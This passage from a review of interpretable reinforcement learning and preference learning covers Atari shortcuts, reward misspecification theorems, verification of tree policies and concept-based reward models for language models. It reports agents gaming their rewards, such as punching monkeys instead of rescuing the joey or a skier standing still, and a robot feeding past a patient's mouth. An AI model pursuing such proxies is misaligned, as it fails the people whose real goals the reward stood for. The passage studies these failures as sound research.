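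Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, because it predicts success in training but isn't what the task is about. Ordinary neural networks that played from pixels had learned a shortcut too, but importance maps, the usual way of explaining these networks, had hidden it. An importance map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. For Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the three things a good player would watch. But a map shows where the important pixels are, not how the network uses them, so it can look the same whether the network follows the ball or the opponent.

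To check, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in the game. The ball was still visible, so an agent that followed it should have been able to return it. Instead, the SCoBots and the networks both dropped to about random play.

The researchers fixed this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents averaged 17.5 points out of a possible 21, about the same as the earlier agents' 17.2, and they also played well against the invisible opponent. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and agents trained with it didn't rely on the opponent either.

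The fault can be fixed without the tree. Deleting the opponent from the list of objects works just as well for a network that reads that list, and a designer could paint over the opponent when training a network that reads pixels. But the tree was needed to find the fault, because although anyone could have run the test with the invisible opponent on an opaque agent, nobody had a reason to before seeing the tree.

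The tree was readable but still had the same shortcut as the networks, and the shortcut would have stayed there if nobody had read the tree and wondered why it compared the two paddles.

### Using names to repair a reward

Delfosse and colleagues also used their named relations to write extra rewards. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But the game gives more points for punching monkeys than for the rescue, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch.

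The new reward gives the agent points for moving along the route to the joey. It gets one point for each pixel it moves sideways in the correct direction for its current floor, and a fifth of a point for each pixel it climbs. With this reward, SCoBots completed the level every time, which neither the unguided SCoBots nor the pixel-based networks did.

In Skiing, an agent loses points as time passes and learns only at the end how many gates it has cleared, so it can't easily tell which turns were good. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. They then added a reward for speed, and the average score rose to −6,530, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for a human player.

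Here the feature names made the rewards easy to write and correct, but they didn't stop the designers from writing a bad one first. Anyone watching could also notice these faults without reading a tree, since the kangaroo never climbs and the skier stands still. Of the three cases, only Pong shows a readable policy revealing something the agent's behavior had hidden.

### How well the repaired agents play

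The table gives average scores over three training runs. For the "guided" agents, the researchers removed features they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel-based network | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 23 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 0 | 4 |
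| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues' conclusion that SCoBots do at least as well as the networks on every game is roughly true, but in Boxing the guided agents scored 69 and the networks 90. Guidance seems to have done harm there, since the unguided agents scored 97. For Boxing, the researchers removed the objects' previous positions and speeds, among other features, so the guided agent may have had trouble telling which way its opponent was moving. The repair in Pong, also made by removing features, depended on a person knowing which ones to delete.

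The networks were also weaker than they could have been. All the agents trained for 20 million frames, a tenth of what is common for Atari, and on a newer version of the games that sometimes repeats the agent's last action. On the older version, the same type of network scored 10,433 on Asterix and 13,297 on Kangaroo, far more than any SCoBot in the table.

SCoBots also had an unusual advantage, because their object extractor reads positions from the game's memory and is almost never wrong. To imitate a real detector, the researchers hid 5% of the objects and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions of the rest. Only the scores on Kangaroo clearly fell. But the agents in this test used a neural network for the last step, so it doesn't show how well the trees would perform with such errors. A list of objects is also not enough for some games, such as MsPacman, where the agent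 needs the layout of the maze too.

### When the game gets easier

If agents often rely on shortcuts, they should fail when a game changes in ways that would help a person. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* using HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games. Each variation overwrites values in the game's memory while the game runs. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent.

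They tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, without further training. To check that the changes made the games easier, or at least no harder, they also recruited 128 people online (the paper elsewhere gives 134) to test one variation of each of 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. Scores fell slightly on BankHeist, where the change adds police cars but also bigger rewards, and fell more on MsPacman, where the maze was different.

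The table shows the results for three opaque agents on three of these games. DQN is a standard training algorithm, like PPO, and IMPALA is another that uses a more complex network.

| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after hitting the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |

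To compare games with different scoring scales, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and calculate the change as a share of the original score. If random play earns about −20.7 in both versions of Pong, PPO's margin over it falls 85%, from 38.7 points to 5.7, while IMPALA's falls 10%, from 29.7 to 26.7.

The Kangaroo result fits the earlier finding about monkeys. With the danger gone, the kangaroo could simply walk to her joey, but PPO scored zero, down from 13,525 in the original game. Its high score there evidently didn't show that it had learned to rescue the joey.

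SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games that people played. Color changes hardly affected agents that read lists of objects. But when the game itself changed, these agents usually did much worse too, including SCoBots on some games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing the screen as objects helps but isn't enough.

The drop is relative to each agent's own starting score, so an agent with a small drop can still play the changed game badly. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, but its average across all the variations was still above that of expert human players.

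Blüml and colleagues treat these failures as proof of shortcuts, which seems too strong. An agent trained only on moving cars has never seen a road full of parked ones, so it might fail there simply because the situation is new. The Pong case is more convincing because Delfosse and colleagues had already seen in a tree which cue the agent was using. When an opaque agent's score drops, we know that something is wrong but not what. With a readable tree, someone can trace the failed decision to a particular comparison.

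### Turning a question about a tree into a proof

Reading and testing a policy can both miss rare faults. Formal verification uses software to prove that the policy has some property in every state the property covers, or to find a state where it doesn't. The user writes the property as a formula, and a program called a solver searches for values that violate it. If the solver shows that none exist, it has proved the property.

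Take the two-comparison CartPole tree, and suppose we want to know whether it ever pushes left when the pole leans more than 0.1 radians to the right and is still falling that way. The solver looks for a state with

- a pole angle above 0.1,
- an angular velocity above 0, and
- "push left" as the tree's action.

The tree has two paths to "push left". One requires an angle of −0.02 or less, which contradicts the first condition, and the other requires an angular velocity of −0.30 or less, which contradicts the second. So no state that meets both conditions leads to "push left". Two checks are enough to prove this for infinitely many states because a tree divides all possible states into a small number of regions with one action each.

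This property concerns a single action. To prove that the pole never falls, the solver also needs a model of the environment that describes how each push affects the pole.

Bastani and colleagues proved a property of this kind for a toy version of Pong in which the paddle moves along the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. The state consists of the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so within each region of states the next state is a linear function of the current one.

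They wanted to prove that the agent never loses, but a solver can't check an endless game step by step. So they proved that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a trip down and back takes at most 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps. Each time the ball returns, the same argument applies again, so the agent never loses.

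Bastani and colleagues therefore had the solver look for a starting state from which the ball doesn't come back, and it found the one near the edge of the screen described earlier. They saw from this example that the tree took a clearly bad action in one region, so they added a comparison at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region. When they ran the solver again, it proved that the agent never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. Making the paddle one unit longer also removed the problem, without any change to the tree.

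In this case, the solver found the fault, so the user didn't have to notice it by reading the tree. The tree's structure made the fault easy to repair. But somebody still had to know to rule out losing the ball.

### What a proof depends on

The proof for toy Pong is complete because its model describes the game exactly. For more realistic tasks, Bastani and colleagues had to prove something weaker.

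In one cart-pole task, researchers wanted to prove that the pole never tips beyond a set angle if all four state features start within 0.05 of zero. Because the equations of motion are not linear, they used a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is nearly upright. Unlike in Pong, they had no argument that could be repeated for all future steps, so they proved the property only for the first ten steps of episodes that lasted up to 200.

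They also tried to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles towards upright and stays there. Neither the original network nor its tree was stable. Both still had perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. So they distilled a new tree from a controller designed to be stable. To prove that the new tree was stable, the software searched for a quantity, similar to energy, that is zero when the pole is upright and at rest and decreases over time from every other nearby state. It found one that works for every state whose features are all within 0.03 of zero. This proof also relies on an approximation of the physics, but a more accurate one.

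They had no model of Atari Pong, so they could prove only robustness, meaning that small changes in the state features don't change the action. In the earlier CartPole state, with an angle of 0.03 and an angular velocity of −0.20, the two-comparison tree pushes right. It would push left if the angle fell by 0.05 or the angular velocity by 0.10, so errors smaller than 0.05 can't change the action. In Pong, the corresponding margin ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 at five randomly chosen states.

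Robustness doesn't show that the action is right. A tree that follows the opponent's paddle could be just as robust as one that follows the ball.

Besides a tree, a proof therefore needs a written statement of the property, a model that predicts the next state in terms of the same features the tree reads, and correct measurements of those features. If a camera supplies the pole angle, the proof covers what the tree does with the reported angle, but not what happens when the camera is wrong.

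Software can check a policy for faults without a person reading it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through VIPER's deep trees by hand, but software analyzed each state of the 769-node Atari Pong tree in about three seconds. A solver could also have checked whether the SCoBot's move in Pong could change when only the opponent's position changed, but the difficulty was that nobody had thought to ask.

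### Testing an agent's values with a few questions

Verifying a tree shows what an agent will do. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask whether a person can check what an agent is trying to achieve with a short test, much like a driving test. They call an agent aligned if, from any starting state, its policy earns as much as the best possible policy under the person's reward function. A looser version allows a shortfall of up to a small amount ε.

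Their main result assumes that the person's reward and the robot's are both weighted sums of the same features, and that the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts optimally for its own reward. Under these assumptions, the test can check that the robot's weights lead to the right choices without finding their exact values.

The cleaning robot from the previous section shows why this takes so few questions. Its quiet policy gives up four clean rooms for four hours of silence. Suppose the owner values an hour of silence at 3 points and a clean room at 1, so the quiet policy is right. A rational robot will choose it whenever

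4 × (its weight on silence) − 4 × (its weight on rooms) > 0.

The owner therefore needs to ask the robot only whether it would rather produce one more hour of silence or one more clean room. A robot with weights of 30 and 10 passes, and so does one with weights of 2 and 1.9, although the second robot's values are quite different from the owner's. The inequality has to be strict because a robot that gives both features a weight of zero has no reason to choose or avoid the quiet policy.

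In a larger task, every state where one action is better than another adds an inequality like this. Many are redundant, because any weights that satisfy the others also satisfy them. Brown and colleagues remove these with standard optimization software and turn each remaining inequality into a question.

One example is a grid world where reaching the green goal earns 50 points, crossing a white square loses 1 and crossing water loses 50. Two questions are enough to test any rational robot. The first checks whether it prefers going to the goal over crossing more white squares, and the second checks whether it prefers crossing white squares over crossing water.

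They also prove that a person who can design the test environments needs only two to check a rational robot across an infinite family of environments with the same states and reward. However, the person has to see the robot's entire policy in both.

Questions about actions are less informative. If a person can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, no set of answers can prove that it is exactly aligned, partly because the robot might choose differently the next time. Brown and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which states to ask about. The most accurate method judged nearly every robot correctly in random grid worlds, but the tests could still pass a misaligned robot.

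People usually can't write down their reward, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from comparisons in a simulated driving task. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, chosen from 100 comparisons. In a pilot with real people's answers, accuracy fell to 72%. That is too low to rely on for safety, but the pilot was too small to show how much the method could improve.

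The test would catch only some of the faults in this section. In Kangaroo, a person could ask whether the agent prefers a game in which it punches many monkeys or one in which it rescues the joey, and an agent that values points would give the wrong answer. The Pong agent's reward, however, was correct. If the agent judged two recorded games by their scores, it would answer every question correctly and still miss the ball when its opponent disappeared. The assumption of rationality excludes such an agent, so passing the test is little evidence that a policy hasn't learned a shortcut.

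## What if the user cares about something that has no named feature?

All methods that ask about named features, including PASTEL, assume that the list of features is complete. But somebody usually writes the list before meeting the user, and is likely to leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, such an omission can do unlimited harm.

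### How a missing attribute loses out

Suppose a household robot divides 12 hours a day among cleaning, cooking and repairs. Spending h hours on a task gives the owner log₂(h) points, so doubling the time adds one point. The owner's utility is the total points from all three tasks, but the robot's reward has named features only for cleaning and cooking.

| Hours of cleaning, cooking, repairs | Robot's reward | Owner's utility |
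|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.64 | 5.64 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 5.75, 5.75, 0.5 | 5.05 | 4.05 |
| 5.9995, 5.9995, 0.001 | 5.17 | −4.80 |

At first the robot spends too long on repairs, so a higher reward also helps the owner, but after the second row a higher reward hurts the owner. Between the last two rows, the robot gains 0.12 points and the owner loses almost nine.

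The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The user's utility is continuous and goes up whenever any attribute does.
- The attributes share a limited resource, here the 12 hours.
- Going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the user. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set.)
- At least one unnamed attribute has enough room to fall.
- The agent keeps raising its reward towards the highest possible value.

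The user's utility then eventually falls below any given level and stays there. For example, among the divisions of the day worth at least 0 to the user, the one that earns the robot the most reward leaves about 100 seconds for repairs. Moving half of those seconds to cleaning raises the reward further, so the new division must be worth less than 0. A robot that keeps raising its reward eventually earns more than any division worth at least 0 allows, and from then on the user's utility stays below 0. The same argument works for −10 or −1,000.

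Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Optimizing any two that the designer names eventually leaves total utility lower than it was at the start.

The reviews published online by NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, are more skeptical. One reviewer restated the main theorem in a way that makes it sound almost like a tautology, and thought the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement-learning problem. Another objected that today's agents do specific, limited tasks. In practice a lot depends on how far the unnamed attribute can fall. If the robot had to spend at least an hour on each task, it would stop at the fourth row, and the owner would be only slightly worse off than at the start.

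### Does the theorem apply to small trees?

PASTEL picks from a finite pool of trees, so the harm can be no greater than that of picking the worst tree. If the first four rows of the table were the robot's only options, maximizing the reward would leave the owner with 1.08 points less than the best option would.

But a small tree can still behave in an extreme way. "Never do repairs" takes no comparisons, so a size limit rules out complicated policies but not extreme ones. A limited loss can also be more than the user would accept. Someone who tells PASTEL about reward and depth may get the two-comparison CartPole tree, which is no use to them if they plan to start the cart near the edge and no listed attribute covers that. The theorem is more of a worry when a neural network trains on a readable reward, as in the reward-tree studies, because the optimization is much stronger.

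Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is to make the agent hold every unnamed attribute constant. A reviewer pointed out that the agent would then have to keep cutting back a tree growing in the garden if nobody had named its height.

The other is to let the user change the reward regularly, naming whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of the shared resource. In the first row of the table, an extra hour of cleaning or cooking is worth four times as much as an extra hour of repairs, so the owner should name cleaning and cooking. By the third row, an extra hour of repairs is worth 2.5 times as much as an hour of either, so the owner should name repairs. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for an agent that wastes nothing. The same reviewer objected that an owner who could calculate all this would already know their full utility function.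 PASTEL also returns to the user repeatedly, but always with the same attributes, so it would need a way to add new ones.

### Weights that the answers can't settle

Even if the list of features is complete, the weights can be wrong. As the PASTEL example showed, a weighted sum can't represent the preferences of a user who wants the shallowest tree above some level of reward, and asking the user more questions won't fix that.

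Strongly correlated attributes cause a different problem, because users who weight them differently still make mostly the same choices. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) models two attributes whose differences between options follow a normal distribution. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a user with the weights reversed disagree on 43% of comparisons if the attributes are uncorrelated, 8% if the correlation is 0.95, and less than 4% if it is 0.99. At 0.99, a session of 20 questions would probably contain at most one that tells them apart. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) covers the general case, in which some error remains even with infinite data of the same kind.

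Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own, so they fit both a reward for stopping for pedestrians with dogs and a reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs. A car trained on the first reward might not stop for a stray. In their method, the person picks a situation and the system reports how much each feature contributes to the reward there. If the person rejects the explanation, the system offers explanations from other rewards that fit the data, and the person picks the closest. A low weight on "dog" would reveal the fault before the car encountered a stray, but only because "dog" is already a named feature.

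Users may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that watches such a person choose, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. It first assumes only that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. The system can then do almost as well as the person by treating their latest choice as the best one. But no algorithm can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the person values the other options, because someone who settles on thrillers early gives little evidence about comedies. If the person's choices stay noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, and their estimates of what they like improve over time, the system can recover the values from how often they choose each option.

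These results, like PASTEL itself, assume that the person's true preferences stay fixed. Each answer updates PASTEL's current estimate, so its weights could adjust to a user who changed their mind, but 20 questions leave little time for that.

### Rewards that pass the test and fail the task

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained neural-network rewards for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. The inputs were meaningful quantities such as joint angles and distances. Each task had 52,326 comparisons, generated from the true reward.

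| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the true reward | Success when trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so the failures came from the reward, not from the policy's training.

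In the feeding task, nearly all the examples brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a small signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a small distance. If the difference is 10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, it is 0 at the mouth and −10 when the spoon is 10 cm behind it, so the network gave more reward for going past the mouth than for stopping there. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The relevant quantity was on the list, but the network used it wrongly. Removing irrelevant inputs made no difference, although it had helped a great deal in the reaching task.

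Leaving out a relevant input was worse. When the reward network had no information about the food on the spoon, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so a feature can be essential to the reward even when the policy doesn't need it.

The scratching task is the best evidence here for named features. The network had all the low-level information it needed, but neither more data nor a larger network helped. Performance improved drastically once the researchers added a feature called "scratched", which records whether the robot has performed the scratching motion. But that feature is close to being the goal itself, and somebody has to know to add it.

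### When depth stands in for understanding

Some attributes are on the list as substitutes for something the user wants that is hard to compute. For example, a user who asks PASTEL for a shallow tree probably wants a policy they can understand.

If a designer gives the CartPole trees one more state feature, the central five-term sum from the MLES program, a single comparison, "signal > 0", may be enough to balance the pole. The tree's depth would drop from two to one, but the reader would have to work through a weighted sum to know what the tree will do. A search that favors shallow trees will favor features like this one, because they let a tree use fewer comparisons.

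*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment. In its example, an agent can only occasionally reach a very valuable goal, and must pass through a state with a small negative reward to get there. If the learned reward gives that state a small fraction of the goal's value, the agent maximizes the learned reward by staying in that state forever. The equivalent failure in PASTEL is a tree with a single leaf, which is as shallow as possible but useless.

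Designers could occasionally check the user's understanding directly by asking them to predict what the tree will do, as in the driving study. This takes longer than counting levels, but PASTEL would need it only for the few trees it is about to recommend.

### Noticing that something is missing

In the Bradley-Terry model, β measures how closely a person's choices follow the utility function the system assumes. Most systems fix β in advance, but in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot estimate it. The robot's arm carries a cup to a table, and its list of features has three entries: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The robot pairs each of 19 sets of weights with each of nine values of β, and updates the probability of every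 pair after a person guides the arm. If one set of weights explains the movement well, that set becomes more probable, along with a high β. If none does, the probability spreads over all the sets at the lowest β, which suggests that the list lacks a feature the person cares about.

Staying uncertain about the weights isn't enough to produce this warning. The probabilities of the known sets must add up to one, so with a fixed β they only show which sets are more likely than others.

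Twelve people demonstrated each task. When they steered the cup around the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot's confidence was correctly low, because it had no feature for that. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot drew the wrong conclusion from them with high confidence.

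In a further study, 12 people pushed the robot arm to correct it. Estimating β significantly reduced wrong updates when the push concerned a feature the robot lacked, and did no significant harm when the robot had the feature. However, the robot only learned to disregard pushes about missing features and did not learn what the person wanted.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing feature is harder to detect when the reward model is more flexible, since some setting of the model will fit almost any single input. Their method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. When the user is comparing options, repeating a few questions might help, because a careless user would often contradict themselves, while a user who cares about an unlisted attribute would give the same puzzling answer twice.

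### Adding the missing feature

The system can ask the user to teach it the feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for this called FERL. To teach a feature based on distance from the laptop, a person holds the robot's arm over the laptop and then moves it away. The system assumes that the feature gets weaker at every step, so any two points along the path give a comparison. A path of 39 points, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from about ten such paths, and the robot then works out a weight for it.

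On three tasks, FERL learned rewards closer to the true reward than a network that learned everything from full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. In a simulator, 12 people new to the method taught features that were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. However, most had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who is vaguely unhappy with the robot may not know what is missing, and the researchers doubt that people could teach something as abstract as comfort this way.

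The new feature has a name, but a neural network computes it, so it has the same problems as concept predictors. These include spurious correlations, which made it hard to train FERL on positions and orientations together.

A language model can suggest features without the user having to teach them. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) alternates between asking a language model for missing features and fitting weights to them. The method works only if the model's suggestions match what the user wants, so it would help least with unusual preferences, which a designer is also most likely to have missed. The tests judged success against the true features and involved no people.

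More recent methods focus on features that the data leave unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary a lot across a person's demonstrations, explains in plain language what the robot has inferred, and asks for more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar information to direct people's attention when they compare options. Both can recover a feature that the user forgot to demonstrate, but the second assumes a list of candidate features and can ask only about those on it.

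### Would an opaque reward model do better?

An opaque reward model can learn a preference without a list of named features. If a user dislikes jerky movements and compares videos accordingly, a neural network can learn this from the comparisons even if nobody has named the quality. A weighted sum of named features can't represent the preference unless one of them captures it, however many questions the user answers. This is probably the best argument against relying on named features alone.

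But the network can also pick up things the user doesn't care about. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature. Suppose the reward is 60% quality and 40% spurious feature. An option with a quality of 0.9 and a spurious score of 0.1 gets 0.58, while an option with a quality of 0.5 and a spurious score of 0.9 gets 0.66, so the worse option ranks higher. The harder a system searches for high rewards, the more options of the second kind it finds.

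Both types of reward can miss something important, but people can find the gap more easily when the features are named. The owner of the household robot can look at a list that reads "cleaning, cooking" and ask about repairs. With an opaque model, they would probably learn of the gap only when something broke. Tien and colleagues needed maps of the network's sensitivity to each input to work out what their rewards had learned, even though they knew the right answer. Still, noticing an absence is harder than noticing an error, and no experiment described here tested whether users would spot a missing item.

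To check whether the list of features is missing something, a designer could train an opaque model on the same answers as the weighted sum and compare their predictions on new questions. If the opaque model does much better, the list is probably incomplete. In the heart-transplant study, language models that also read participants' explanations predicted slightly worse than the weighted sum, which is mild evidence that the six attributes covered most of what those people cared about. Equal accuracy wouldn't prove that the list is complete, because an attribute that never varied among the options can't affect anyone's answers.

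## Does the approach carry over to language models and large agents?

No short tree over named features reproduces what a language model does. Most of the readable policies described so far take in at most a few dozen named numbers and choose among a handful of actions. A language model's state is all the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token texts, and a working agent may read hundreds of thousands of tokens. The 500th token also has no fixed meaning in the way that "pole angle" does, so a tree can't sensibly compare it with a threshold. Kohler and colleagues found no small policy that solved an Atari game with 180 state features, and language is far harder.

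Researchers have mostly carried over the readable reward and the readable record of preferences, rather than the readable policy. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The reward model learns from people's comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula and is usually as opaque as the policy. Designers can make the reward model readable and leave the policy opaque, as with the reward trees for the jet.

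### A reward model with ten named concepts

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) puts a concept bottleneck inside the reward model. One part of the model scores each response on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Another part assigns each concept a weight based on the prompt. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

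Suppose response A scores 0.9 on correctness and 0.4 on readability, and response B scores 0.6 and 0.9. For a medical question, the weights might be 0.7 and 0.3, so A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.69. For a bedtime story, they might be 0.2 and 0.8, so A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.84. A user can read the scores and the weights but can't see why the network produced those weights for that prompt. Some of the names also explain very little. For example, "helpfulness" is nearly the whole goal, much like the "scratched" feature in the robot task.

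The model learns its concepts from labels that record which of two responses is better on one concept. The dataset, UltraFeedback, has about 64,000 prompts, so labelling a single pair per prompt on every concept would take 640,000 labels. Laguna and colleagues therefore buy labels in batches and pick the ones with the highest expected information gain:

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

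Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 bits to 1. Suppose two versions of the model both fit the labels so far. One gives a 90% chance that response A is more correct, and the other gives 10%. Their average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version alone has an entropy of only 0.47, so the label is worth 0.53 bits. If both versions say 50%, the gain is zero, because the pair looks like a toss-up whichever version is right. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would favor the least useful labels. This is presumably a misprint.)

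Over five random seeds, this rule improved the accuracy of the concepts fastest. Picking the labels with the highest predicted variance made no significant difference, perhaps because variance is also high for labels that are close to 50/50. Accuracy at predicting the preferred response was about the same under every rule.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers calculated the "preferences" as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts, so no preference could depend on anything else. The experiment shows how to learn named concepts efficiently, but it can't show whether these ten cover what people want. The researchers also didn't train a language model on the reward.

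### Finding the concepts in the data

A designer can also start from people's choices and look for the concepts that explain them. The main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns a long list of meaningless numbers into a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025) applied it to six preference datasets and found that 5 to 10 plain-language concepts accounted for much of the preference signal that could be predicted from an opaque text representation.

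Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, give a fuller account with seven datasets. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair.
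3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it describe the difference in a phrase. Keep the phrase only if another model, given the phrase alone, can tell which response in new pairs has more of the feature.
4. Predict people's choices from the features, holding the length of the responses constant.

On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these features scored 0.672 on average and an opaque reward model scored 0.766. The features' improvement over guessing was about two thirds as large as the opaque model's. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so this figure applies only to more subjective conversations.

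The table shows how much some features change a response's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without a clarifying question | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
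| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

A model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to sound certain when it isn't. On LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, but people overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. Three quarters of the raters behind the sustainability result were politically center or left, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere.

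Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained an opaque reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely changed. As in the Pong repair, people could remove an unwanted cue once they had identified it.

Developers can also use the features to limit personalization to harmless matters. On average, raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning only this preference for each person, from 16 conversations each, improved predictions by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it lets a developer adapt formatting to each person without also tailoring answers to flatter their politics.

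A language model wrote these names after the fact, and Movva and colleagues warn that a short phrase rarely captures everything a feature responds to. When raters explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, while 33% matched at least one of four inactive ones. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such features into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a few of them.

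### Letting a language model ask the questions

A list of features drawn from thousands of raters may still miss what one user wants. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4 interview people, a method they call GATE. GPT-4 asks questions likely to be informative given the answers so far, such as what hobbies someone enjoys and why. A model then uses the transcript to predict the person's answers to new questions.

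In the study, 388 people each spent up to five minutes describing their preferences. The tasks were choosing news articles, judging when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and deciding which email addresses look valid. Open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than the alternatives on articles and emails. On the moral task, they did about as well as a paragraph written by the user. The score reflects both how quickly and how accurately a method learns. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less.

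A transcript is readable, but it has no weights, so a user can't see how the model will trade one wish against another. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combine the interview with a weighted sum. Their system, OPEN, follows an earlier version of GATE and uses GPT-4 only for the parts that involve language:

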